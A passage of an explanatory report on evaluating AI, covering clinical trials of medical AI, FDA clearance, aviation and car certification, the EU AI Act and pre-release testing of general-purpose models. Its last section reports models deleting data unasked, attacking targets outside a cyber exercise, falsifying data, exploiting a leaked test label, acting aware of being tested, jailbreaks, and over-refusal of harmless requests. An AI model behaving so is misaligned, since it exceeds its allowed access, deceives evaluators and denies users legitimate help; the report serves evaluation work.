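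The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports that 26.0 per cent of the 1,568 patients in the AI group died of heart disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a heart problem within six months, compared with 26.4 per cent of the 1,461 patients in the other group. After allowing for timing, the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) gives a plausible range from 14 per cent fewer such events to 14 per cent more. These figures come from a conference presentation, which receives less scrutiny than a full journal paper.

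Doctors' decisions did change. Among patients the tool did not class as having a blockage, 5 per cent in the AI group had an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, compared with 9 per cent in the other group. Among those it classed as having a blockage, 82 per cent in the AI group got a statin, compared with 68 per cent in the other group. Avoiding an unnecessary invasive examination benefits patients even if their later health is the same. Kristina Lambrakis, who led the study, said that outcomes would probably improve only if doctors used the tool's advice more.

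An older trial in Copenhagen shows more directly how a good alert can fail to change what operators do. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and warned dispatchers of suspected cardiac arrests. Between September 2018 and December 2019, a computer randomly showed or hid each warning. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when the warning was shown and 90.5 per cent of 336 when it was hidden. Chance could explain the difference, and showing the warnings did not help dispatchers recognise arrests sooner.

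The software usually detected an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised it. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite a visible warning. But more than four in five warnings were false, so they had good reason to hesitate. If dispatchers had acted on every warning in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

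The trial's design made a benefit hard to show. Blomberg and colleagues planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, which required 356 calls in each group at 95 per cent power. But they included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of those without help, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. Detecting the 2.6-point difference they observed would require about 1,700 arrests in each group at 80 per cent power.

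Carry-over may also have hidden part of any benefit, because the same dispatchers handled calls with warnings shown and calls with warnings hidden. A dispatcher who had learned from earlier warnings which phrases to listen for could have used that knowledge when the computer hid a warning.

### Doctors who stop opening the tool

The SHAKED study measured how use changes during a shift, which most trials leave out. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60 per cent of patients in the first hour would open it for about 13 per cent in the eighth.

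Use also fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the four weeks, which could be a separate effect of the novelty wearing off. Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue. This is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also have more patients waiting, or may already have made the decisions they would have used SHAKED for. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have used it when they thought it was worth the effort.

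Low use makes any benefit harder to detect. Trials normally compare everyone in the AI group with everyone in the other group, whether or not anybody opened the tool. If doctors open it for 30 per cent of patients and it helps only those patients, the average effect is 30 per cent of what it would be with full use, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many patients. Analysing only the patients for whom doctors opened the tool would mean the comparison was no longer random, because doctors chose those patients, often because their cases were complex.

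AI Consult switched from a button to background checks, so clinicians no longer have to remember to use it, though a tired clinician can still ignore a yellow box. For the sepsis alert, the hospital should record responses by hour of shift and check whether the benefit disappears towards morning.

### Trials that outlast the model

Developers often object that a model will be obsolete before a trial of it ends, and the trials above give this objection some support. The RAPIDx team registered its trial in December 2020 (ANZCTR's *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (2020)) and presented results in September 2024. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in early 2026. By then, its software had moved from version 1.7 to at least version 2.1.

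The results of an old trial can still be useful for judging a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on past Norwegian scans. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. The figures for interval cancers were nearly the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. This gives little reason to think that the update made MASAI's main result worse, or that it would have reduced interval cancers much further. Findings about operators may stay relevant for even longer. For example, dispatchers who distrust an alert because most of its warnings are false will not trust its replacement unless false warnings become rarer.

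Researchers can also shorten trials by choosing outcomes that appear sooner or more often. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests in its summary of the Kenyan trial that future studies may need to measure the process of care or combine several outcomes. Such trials can be smaller. In the table of sample sizes, 1,500 patients in each group are enough to detect a five-point improvement in treatment plans. But in both the Kenyan and the Australian trial, decisions improved without any clear change in patients' health, so both tools would have been judged successful if researchers had looked only at decisions.

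Some process measures are better evidence of benefit than others. Drug trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks, so more prescriptions for the right patients are a reasonable sign of benefit. No comparable evidence links better notes to fewer treatment failures. *Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography*, the plan for a trial at two Canadian heart centres, avoids this problem by measuring how many invasive heart examinations find no serious blockage. Patients benefit directly from having fewer such examinations. However, in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025) note a lack of high-quality evidence about AI's effect on crucial outcomes in cardiology.

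Another way to save time is to run the trial through routine records. In the Copenhagen trial, a computer assigned 5,242 calls in 16 months, so dispatchers didn't have to recruit anyone, and the researchers identified the true cardiac arrests from a national registry. This works well when the outcome is clear and staff record it in the same way for both groups. It would work badly if the sepsis trial counted recorded cases of sepsis, because alerts can lead staff to record more cases, which would make the alerts appear to cause the illness. Deaths would be a more reliable measure, but they are rare, so the trial would again need many patients.

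In a platform trial, researchers keep one trial running while they add new versions of a tool and drop old ones. Several versions can share a comparison group, so testing three together with 3,000 patients per group takes 12,000 patients, compared with 18,000 for three separate trials. A version added a year later needs new comparison patients from that year, because other care may have improved in the meantime. Tiny effects are also still hard to detect. The main advantage of a platform trial is that the approvals, data connections and trained staff are already in place when the next version arrives.

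These replies answer the objection for tools whose outcomes are common and appear quickly, such as the sepsis alert. They are weaker for a tool that changes every few months and is meant to prevent something rare. A hospital using such a tool may have to rely on process measures and admit that it does not know whether the tool helps patients live longer.

### When no operator checks the answer

All these trials left a person in charge of the decision. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), Nichol, Youssef and colleagues asked fourteen experts how established principles of research ethics apply when AI gives a result without a specialist's review. Their example was software that checks photographs of the retina for eye damage in young people with diabetes. The experts took part in two surveys and a final meeting over six months. In the second survey, they reached at least 80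 per cent agreement on nine statements and moderate agreement on two, and were split on four.

The experts agreed that researchers should compare the tool with the care an ophthalmologist would provide, and should report whom they tested it on and how its risks differ between groups. They also wanted patients to have clearer ways to contribute to the evaluation, and to understand that researchers might use their data for other purposes. They disagreed about whether evaluating AI differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment. In the meeting, they accepted that there are differences, but not that these necessarily require a new ethical framework.

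The result of a trial could depend on whether it follows patients beyond diagnosis. Suppose 100 children have eye damage. An ophthalmologist would detect it in 90 per cent of the children she examined, but only 50 reach her, so she finds and treats 45. An AI tool at the diabetes clinic detects only 80 per cent, but it screens 95 children and finds 76. If half of those 76 then see an ophthalmologist, 38 get treatment. A trial that stopped at diagnosis would favour the AI, though following the children to treatment would show that fewer were treated. The real tool was more accurate than clinicians, according to one panellist, but patients who test positive still have to reach treatment.

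Most of the panel thought that decisions about using such a tool should take access to treatment into account, even though trials cannot be expected to fix a health system. Opinions differed on the value of a diagnosis without treatment. One expert asked whether researchers may simply observe how many children with a positive result see a specialist, or have a duty to book appointments for those who don't. Booking appointments would protect the children, but it would make the tool look more useful than it would be in a clinic that doesn't offer this help. Researchers could wait for a fixed period, count the children who had arranged an appointment by then, and book appointments for the rest.

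Only ten experts completed the panel's second survey, so eight votes could count as strong agreement, and the discussion centred on a single screening tool. The panel's advice is harder to apply to emergencies. In Copenhagen, the researchers obtained written consent from the dispatchers, whose behaviour they were studying, but callers and patients had no chance to consent. Proceeding without their consent is easier to defend when a trained dispatcher still decides whether to send an ambulance than if the software decided alone.

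## Certifying systems with a fixed task and fixed conditions

Regulators seldom require a randomised trial before a company may sell an AI tool. More often they ask for evidence that the tool meets stated requirements when people use it for a stated task in stated conditions. This approach works best for a bounded system, such as the sepsis alert.

### From intended use to safety case

The laws differ between fields but share a basic sequence. The developer states the intended use and operating conditions, derives requirements from them, and gathers evidence that the system meets each one. The developer must also follow set rules for later changes to the system. For the sepsis alert, the statement might cover adults on general wards who have a blood test at least once a day. One requirement would be that the alert shows "no score" instead of a low score when the last blood test is more than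 a day old. The evidence could come from laboratory outages during the silent trial. If the hospital later replaces its laboratory software, someone has to check this requirement again.

A narrow statement of intended use is easier to satisfy. If the alert works badly for patients on dialysis, the developer can exclude them. The certificate will then be accurate, but the ward will still have dialysis patients, and nurses will have to remember that the alert is not meant for them.

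| | Term for the task or conditions | Who decides | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Intended use | Food and Drug Administration | New submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change |
| Aircraft software | System requirements and operating environment | Aviation authority | New evidence for the affected parts |
| Driverless cars in California | Operational design domain | Department of Motor Vehicles | Amended permit |
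| High-risk AI in the EU | Intended purpose | The developer or an outside body, depending on the use | New assessment, unless the developer specified the change in advance |

In some fields, the developer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Suppose the hospital claims that wrong-patient messages will rarely go uncaught. It might cite a silent trial of 3,000 messages, none about the wrong patient, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of wrong-patient messages. If nurses caught 60 per cent of planted errors in an experiment, the limit for uncaught messages would fall to 4 in 10,000. At 20,000 messages a year, the hospital would have to argue that up to eight expected uncaught errors is acceptable.

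A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by arguing that the 3,000 messages may not be independent, or that the nurses in the experiment may have been less tired than those on a night shift. The main weakness of a safety case is that the organisation seeking approval usually writes it, and can easily look only for evidence that supports the conclusion it wants.

Outside reviewers reduce this risk. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a review that examines how people built and used a system as well as its results. Reviewers interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and rate each stage against a list of good practices. The researchers tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They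 did not try to show that better development processes lead to better systems, a premise that much certification relies on, particularly in aviation.

### Substantial equivalence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. Devices in the highest class typically need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices cleared by 2023. Of these, 668 took the 510(k) route and three went through premarket approval. The other 20 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device that have no suitable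 predicate but do not need premarket approval.

To clear a device, the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as the predicate, a device already on the market. If the technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that the agency relies partly on its earlier decision about the predicate. The agency expects more evidence when the devices differ more in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. But the law lets it request only the minimum information it needs to decide whether devices with different technology are equivalent.

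The FDA judges intended use mainly from the proposed labelling. Moving from adults to children, from hospital to home, or from diagnosis to screening can create a new intended use, which rules out the 510(k) route. One of the FDA's examples is a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. To sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, the manufacturer needs premarket approval and a study of patients' outcomes, because the device could destroy tissue safely without improving the rhythm. Similarly, a company that says its software flags patients at risk of sepsis has less to prove than one that says its software prevents deaths, so companies have a reason to keep their claims modest.

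A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose each comparison is too small to detect a two-point drop in sensitivity. If the first device catches 90 per cent of cases and each of the next five is two points worse than its predecessor, the last catches 80 per cent. Comparing each new device with the first, as well as with its predecessor, would expose the decline. The FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to choose an older predicate, but they often choose a recent one.

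### Plans for changing a cleared device

A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission, which is a problem for developers who want to retrain their software every year. They can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA review certain future changes when it reviews the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their effects.

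The manufacturer of the sepsis alert might plan to retrain it each year on recent records. The plan could require every new version to catch at least 75 of 100 patients with sepsis in a fresh set of cases from three hospitals, without raising more false alarms than the original. Versions that met both requirements would not need another review before release. A version that missed either one would fall outside the plan, as would a version for children, however well it performed.

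A rival that later uses the alert as its predicate must compare its product with the version of the alert that existed before any changes under the plan, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. This prevents a decline under the plan from lowering the standard for other companies. But if the alert improves from 75 to 85 detections per 100 cases, the rival still only has to match the version that detected 75.

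A plan that tests only the model can also miss changes in how operators respond. A retrained model might meet both targets but send more of its alerts at the end of a shift, when nurses have the least time to answer them. The manufacturer could include a short test with nurses for any version that changes the number or timing of alerts.

### The study of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They collected trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries and searched for related publications. They could link only 34 devices, or 2.5 per cent, to a registered trial. They describe these trials as prospective, although their table classes four of the 34 as retrospective.

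Twelve of the 34 trials had posted results in the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, and a process measure such as speed of work in three. In only three was it something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. By this standard, three devices had been tested for clinical effectiveness, though not necessarily shown to be effective.

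The share of devices with evidence depends on what researchers count as evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 903 devices, just over half of which had a clinical performance study available at clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that manufacturers had reported collecting at least some data prospectively for 53 of the 691 devices cleared by 2023.

| What researchers looked for | Devices examined | Share that had it |
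|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study at clearance | 903 | 55.9% |
| Data collected at least partly prospectively | 691 | 7.7% |
| A link to a registered trial | 1,357 | 2.5% |
| A registered trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 1,357 | 0.2% |

These figures are compatible because most manufacturers that test their devices use stored records or images. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6 per cent of the orthopaedic devices were tested in a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6 per cent in a formal trial. For the other 22.8 per cent, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to a predicate.

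Abulibdeh and colleagues probably undercounted trials, because they could not open every FDA summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Their method could also miss a trial that began after clearance, because the summary would not mention it. Even if the share of devices with a registered trial were five times what they found, it would be only 12.5 per cent.

### A gap in safety or a different question

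Abulibdeh and colleagues see the lack of trials as a danger to patients. Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Many excluded children or pregnant women, though doctors may still use the devices on them. Companies also use US clearance to sell devices in countries with little capacity to check them. The researchers cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6 per cent were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

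Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of other devices, so the recall figure does not show that AI devices are unusually dangerous. They also mention the first Epic sepsis model's poor results in Michigan. Hospitals adopted that model without FDA clearance, so those results are better evidence that tools need local testing than that the clearance process is faulty.

On the other reading, the 510(k) route works as Congress designed it to. It establishes that a device is about as safe and effective as one already in use, and leaves hospitals, doctors and insurers to decide whether it is worth using. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* defends the route as right for most medical devices, and notes that about 98 per cent of devices requiring premarket review take it. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* also treats authorisation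 and clinical validation as separate questions. For some devices, a trial of patient outcomes would add little. For example, if software measures the volume of a heart chamber as accurately as a specialist does, the company should not have to show that fewer patients die.

The second reading explains the low numbers better, since most of these companies didn't have to run a trial. But it is reassuring only if someone else checks whether the devices help patients, and Abulibdeh and colleagues report that insurers cover cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. A hospital should therefore treat clearance as permission to consider a tool. How much more evidence the hospital needs depends on what the tool changes. Software that speeds up a measurement needs an accuracy test, while an alert that prompts doctors to give antibiotics needs a trial. The study can't show how many devices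 fall into each group, because the researchers did not record how much each device does without a doctor's oversight.

They propose three phases: tests on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards. The order is sensible, but the minimum sizes should not be fixed. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has 80 per cent power to detect a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 10 to about 6.5 per cent. If the outcome affects only 2 per cent of patients, as in the Kenyan trial, the tool would have to reduce that rate to about 0.6 per cent for the trial to have the same power. Trials of 2,000 people for all 1,357 devices would also need about 2.7 million participants. The FDA would do better to require larger trials of fewer devices, starting with those that change treatment.

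### Why learned systems fit aviation standards badly

Aviation authorities want failure rates for critical software that are too low to measure by testing, as Butler and Finelli's calculations showed, so they rely heavily on how engineers build the software. Under the main standard (DO-178C in the US, ED-12C in Europe), engineers divide each system requirement into smaller ones until they can write code for it. They then trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement, because untraceable code might do something nobody asked for.

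Suppose engineers train a neural network to find a runway in a camera image. They can state the overall requirement, but they use a neural network because they can't divide that requirement into rules for each pixel. The program that runs the network may be short and easy to trace, but the same program could recognise cats if engineers loaded different weights, the numbers the network learns in training. The behaviour that matters depends on millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

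Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, because untested code may contain a fault. This check also loses most of its value for a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations for every image. Testing it on a handful of photographs may run almost every line of the program but reveal very little about how the network will respond to a wet runway at dusk.

The joint aviation committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE aims to find ways to certify AI. A frozen network is hard to certify because nobody can work out from the requirements what it will do with an image it has not seen. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a different reason, that AI systems, unlike other flight software, are fundamentally non-deterministic. This is misleading for a frozen network, which normally gives the same answer to the same image every time.

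Engineers can trace requirements to the training and test data instead. If the runway finder has to work in four levels of light, five kinds of weather, three runway surfaces and ten approach angles, there are 600 combinations. Testing each with 300 independent images would take 180,000 images. A test with no mistakes would be useful evidence, but by the rule of three, the error rate in each combination could still be as high as 1 per cent, far above one failure in a billion.

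For this reason, a learned component should not perform a critical function by itself. Conventional software could compare the network's output with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of runways, and warn the pilot if they disagree. Engineers could certify this check in the usual way. The argument for safety would then depend mostly on the check, provided the two methods do not fail under the same conditions.

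### Where the aviation rules stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says its notice responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act and is meant to allow the same framework to be extended to further areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations for particular parts of aviation. A summary for a September 2026 aviation conference (EASA, 2026) still listed the first notice, alongside a proposed third issue of the agency's technical guidance, and described EASA's approach as centred on people, based on risk and covering a system's whole life.

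EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that works with a person as a team (level 2) and more independent automation (level 3). A specialist quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* advised training organisations to focus on level 1 while they wait for rules on the higher levels. According to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the first certified uses may be warnings that an aircraft could overrun the runway, followed by software that detects other traffic. Both have a narrow task, and a pilot can check a warning against other information.

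In the US, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses, gaining experience in small steps and using industry standards where possible. This is sound advice, but the agency did little to follow it when it expanded SMART to nationwide use in 50 days. The roadmap sets a direction for future approvals but does not give manufacturers a complete method for certifying a learned system.

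The joint standard is meant to fill that gap. The committee began work in 2019. Its list of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), analyses why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. The planned standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, covers the development and assurance of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave the end of 2026.

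Until regulators accept a standard, each manufacturer has to agree with them on what evidence is enough. This gives regulators experience with real systems before they settle the rules. It also makes approval slower and less predictable, and companies with similar systems may have to meet different demands.

### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for three stages. The first lets a company test self-driving cars on public roads with a trained driver who can take over at any moment. The second allows tests without a driver in the car, but the company must keep a communication link with the vehicle and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with it. The third permits deployment, or public use outside a test programme. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

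The company must state the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car can drive itself. This is the vehicle's equivalent of an intended use, but engineers can enforce it more directly. They can program a car not to start a journey in fog, whereas a hospital can use the sepsis alert on the wrong ward unless the alert's developers build in a check.

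These permits resemble the stages of a hospital pilot, and the state can return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, it suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. The suspension came after one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the road. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

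The move from the first stage to the second is the hardest to judge because test drivers can mask a car's faults, just as nurses can mask the faults of an alert. If a company drives 300,000 miles with a test driver and has no injury crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one injury crash per 100,000 miles for the car and driver together. If the driver prevented three such crashes, the best estimate for the car alone is also about one per 100,000 miles, and its upper limit is higher still.

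In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and other participating countries recognise the approval. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It first applied only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Later amendments allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour and automated lane changes. The system must alert the driver to take over when it approaches its limits, and must bring the car to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond.

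Regulation 157 sets tests for one fixed task. The UN's newer rules, drafted for automated driving in general, cover too many situations for a list of track tests to be enough. They therefore require a safety case from the manufacturer, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after sale. This approach relies more on the authority's ability to find weak steps in the safety case, so the authority needs engineers who understand the system almost as well as the people who built it.

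### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that EU law already requires an outside body to check, including many medical devices. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, border control, sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Aircraft and cars come under their own laws, so EASA is writing AI requirements for aviation.

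Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. For products such as medical devices, the assessment is part of the existing product check. For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system, then signs a declaration and registers the system. A company could therefore certify its own software for dispatching ambulances, though authorities can inspect it later and require corrections.

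Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, but an ambulance service that buys such software should ask for the test results as well as the declaration, and run its own silent trial. The developer has to repeat the assessment after a substantial change, except for changes to a learning system that it specified in the first assessment. The FDA's change plans allow a similar exception.

The Act also sets rules for testing the listed kinds of system in real-world conditions before release. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority for approval. In many countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once by up to six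 more.

These limits protect participants but would make some useful trials difficult. At the rate of the Copenhagen dispatcher trial, an emergency service would contribute about 490 cardiac arrests in 12 months. Detecting an improvement as small as the one in that trial takes about 3,400 arrests, so roughly seven services of that size would need to take part at once. If callers count as participants, the researchers would also need consent from people trying to save someone's life. A silent trial would be easier to run under these rules, and developers could leave the longer comparison until after certification.

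The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that developers need. So an ambulance service buying dispatch software before December 2027 cannot assume that the developer has completed the Act's assessment. Existing rules on medical devices, data protection and product safety still apply.

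## Assessing general-purpose models before release

Certification depends on a statement of intended use, but the developer of a general-purpose model can only write one so broad that almost nothing follows from it.

### What goes missing without a fixed task

Nobody could list every combination of conditions for a chatbot, as engineers could for the runway finder, because users keep inventing tasks and developers keep building new products on the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. By 29 September, it had added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra to the model's public safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These agents work unattended all day, so they can go wrong in ways that don't arise when a chatbot answers one question.

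Without a list of uses, evaluators also lack a representative sample of cases. OpenAI partly filled this gap by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra produce the next one. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This test on past records has the usual weakness that other users have different tasks. OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it.

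A general-purpose model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model therefore has no single error rate. The sepsis alert is easier to test in this respect, because nurses can't reword its task.

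### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers can't show that a general-purpose model performs every task well, so they test whether it could help someone do serious harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

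Unlike in certification, a high score on these tests is bad news, and a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompts, more time or other tools could bring out abilities that its tests missed. For some tests, it also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

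Refusals can decide the result, as the four tests for the High threshold in biology show.

| What the questions cover | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63% | 90% |
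| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. The adjustment is deliberately pessimistic, since Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. OpenAI treated the model as High, as it had its predecessors. This seems right, because underestimating a model's capabilities could do much more harm than overestimating them.

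The thresholds for Critical are less firm. Astra fell below them on all four of OpenAI's current tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to set. For three of the tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Leakage affects these tests too. In one biology test, which OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that exactly one would, but some interim versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". On a public test of 41 known software flaws, Astra scored 100 per cent, but in one case it failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, much as a hospital tests a sepsis model on later patients.

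### Red-teaming and outside evaluators

In red-teaming, experts try to provoke failures. Many look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacking software, and it added defences against them. Four private firms also tested the safeguards and, unlike ordinary users, could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

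Testers can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from that clean result. Attackers choose their attempts, learn from failures and share what works, so their attempts are neither independent nor typical of ordinary use. The value of the result depends on how skilled the testers were and how much time they had.

Outside evaluators add independence, and some have expertise that the developer lacks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 66.2 per cent and allowed 99 per cent. If 100 of every 100,000 biology requests were harmful, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each extra harmful one. Biologists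 will notice these extra refusals, but the trade-off may be worthwhile if the harm is a pandemic.

Testers often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

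Evaluators may also test a different version from the one users get. OpenAI changed the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, after the UK institute found a weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. In 2026, pre-release tests themselves also affected outside organisations, so developers can no longer assume that a model is harmless until they release it.

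A system card presents these results together for the public. OpenAI revised Astra's system card three times in September, partly to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. But OpenAI based its decision to release the model on a longer internal Safeguards Report, of which it published only a summary. Keeping some details from attackers is reasonable, although it also prevents outsiders from checking the whole argument.

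### GPT-6 Astra from assessment to release

| Date in 2026 | Decision or test | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cybersecurity capability | Staff, under tighter controls |
| Before release | OpenAI's experts and outside organisations test the model | Selected evaluators |
| 1 September | OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold | A small group of testers was to get advanced cybersecurity functions first |
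| 3 September | Release begins | A limited set of organisations |
| Planned for the following days | Wider release with safeguards | Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work on Astra that did not meet the company's stricter security requirements. OpenAI paused the work because it could not rule out the danger, and it did not wait for proof. A hospital would be following the same rule if it switched off an alert because it suspected wrong-patient messages.

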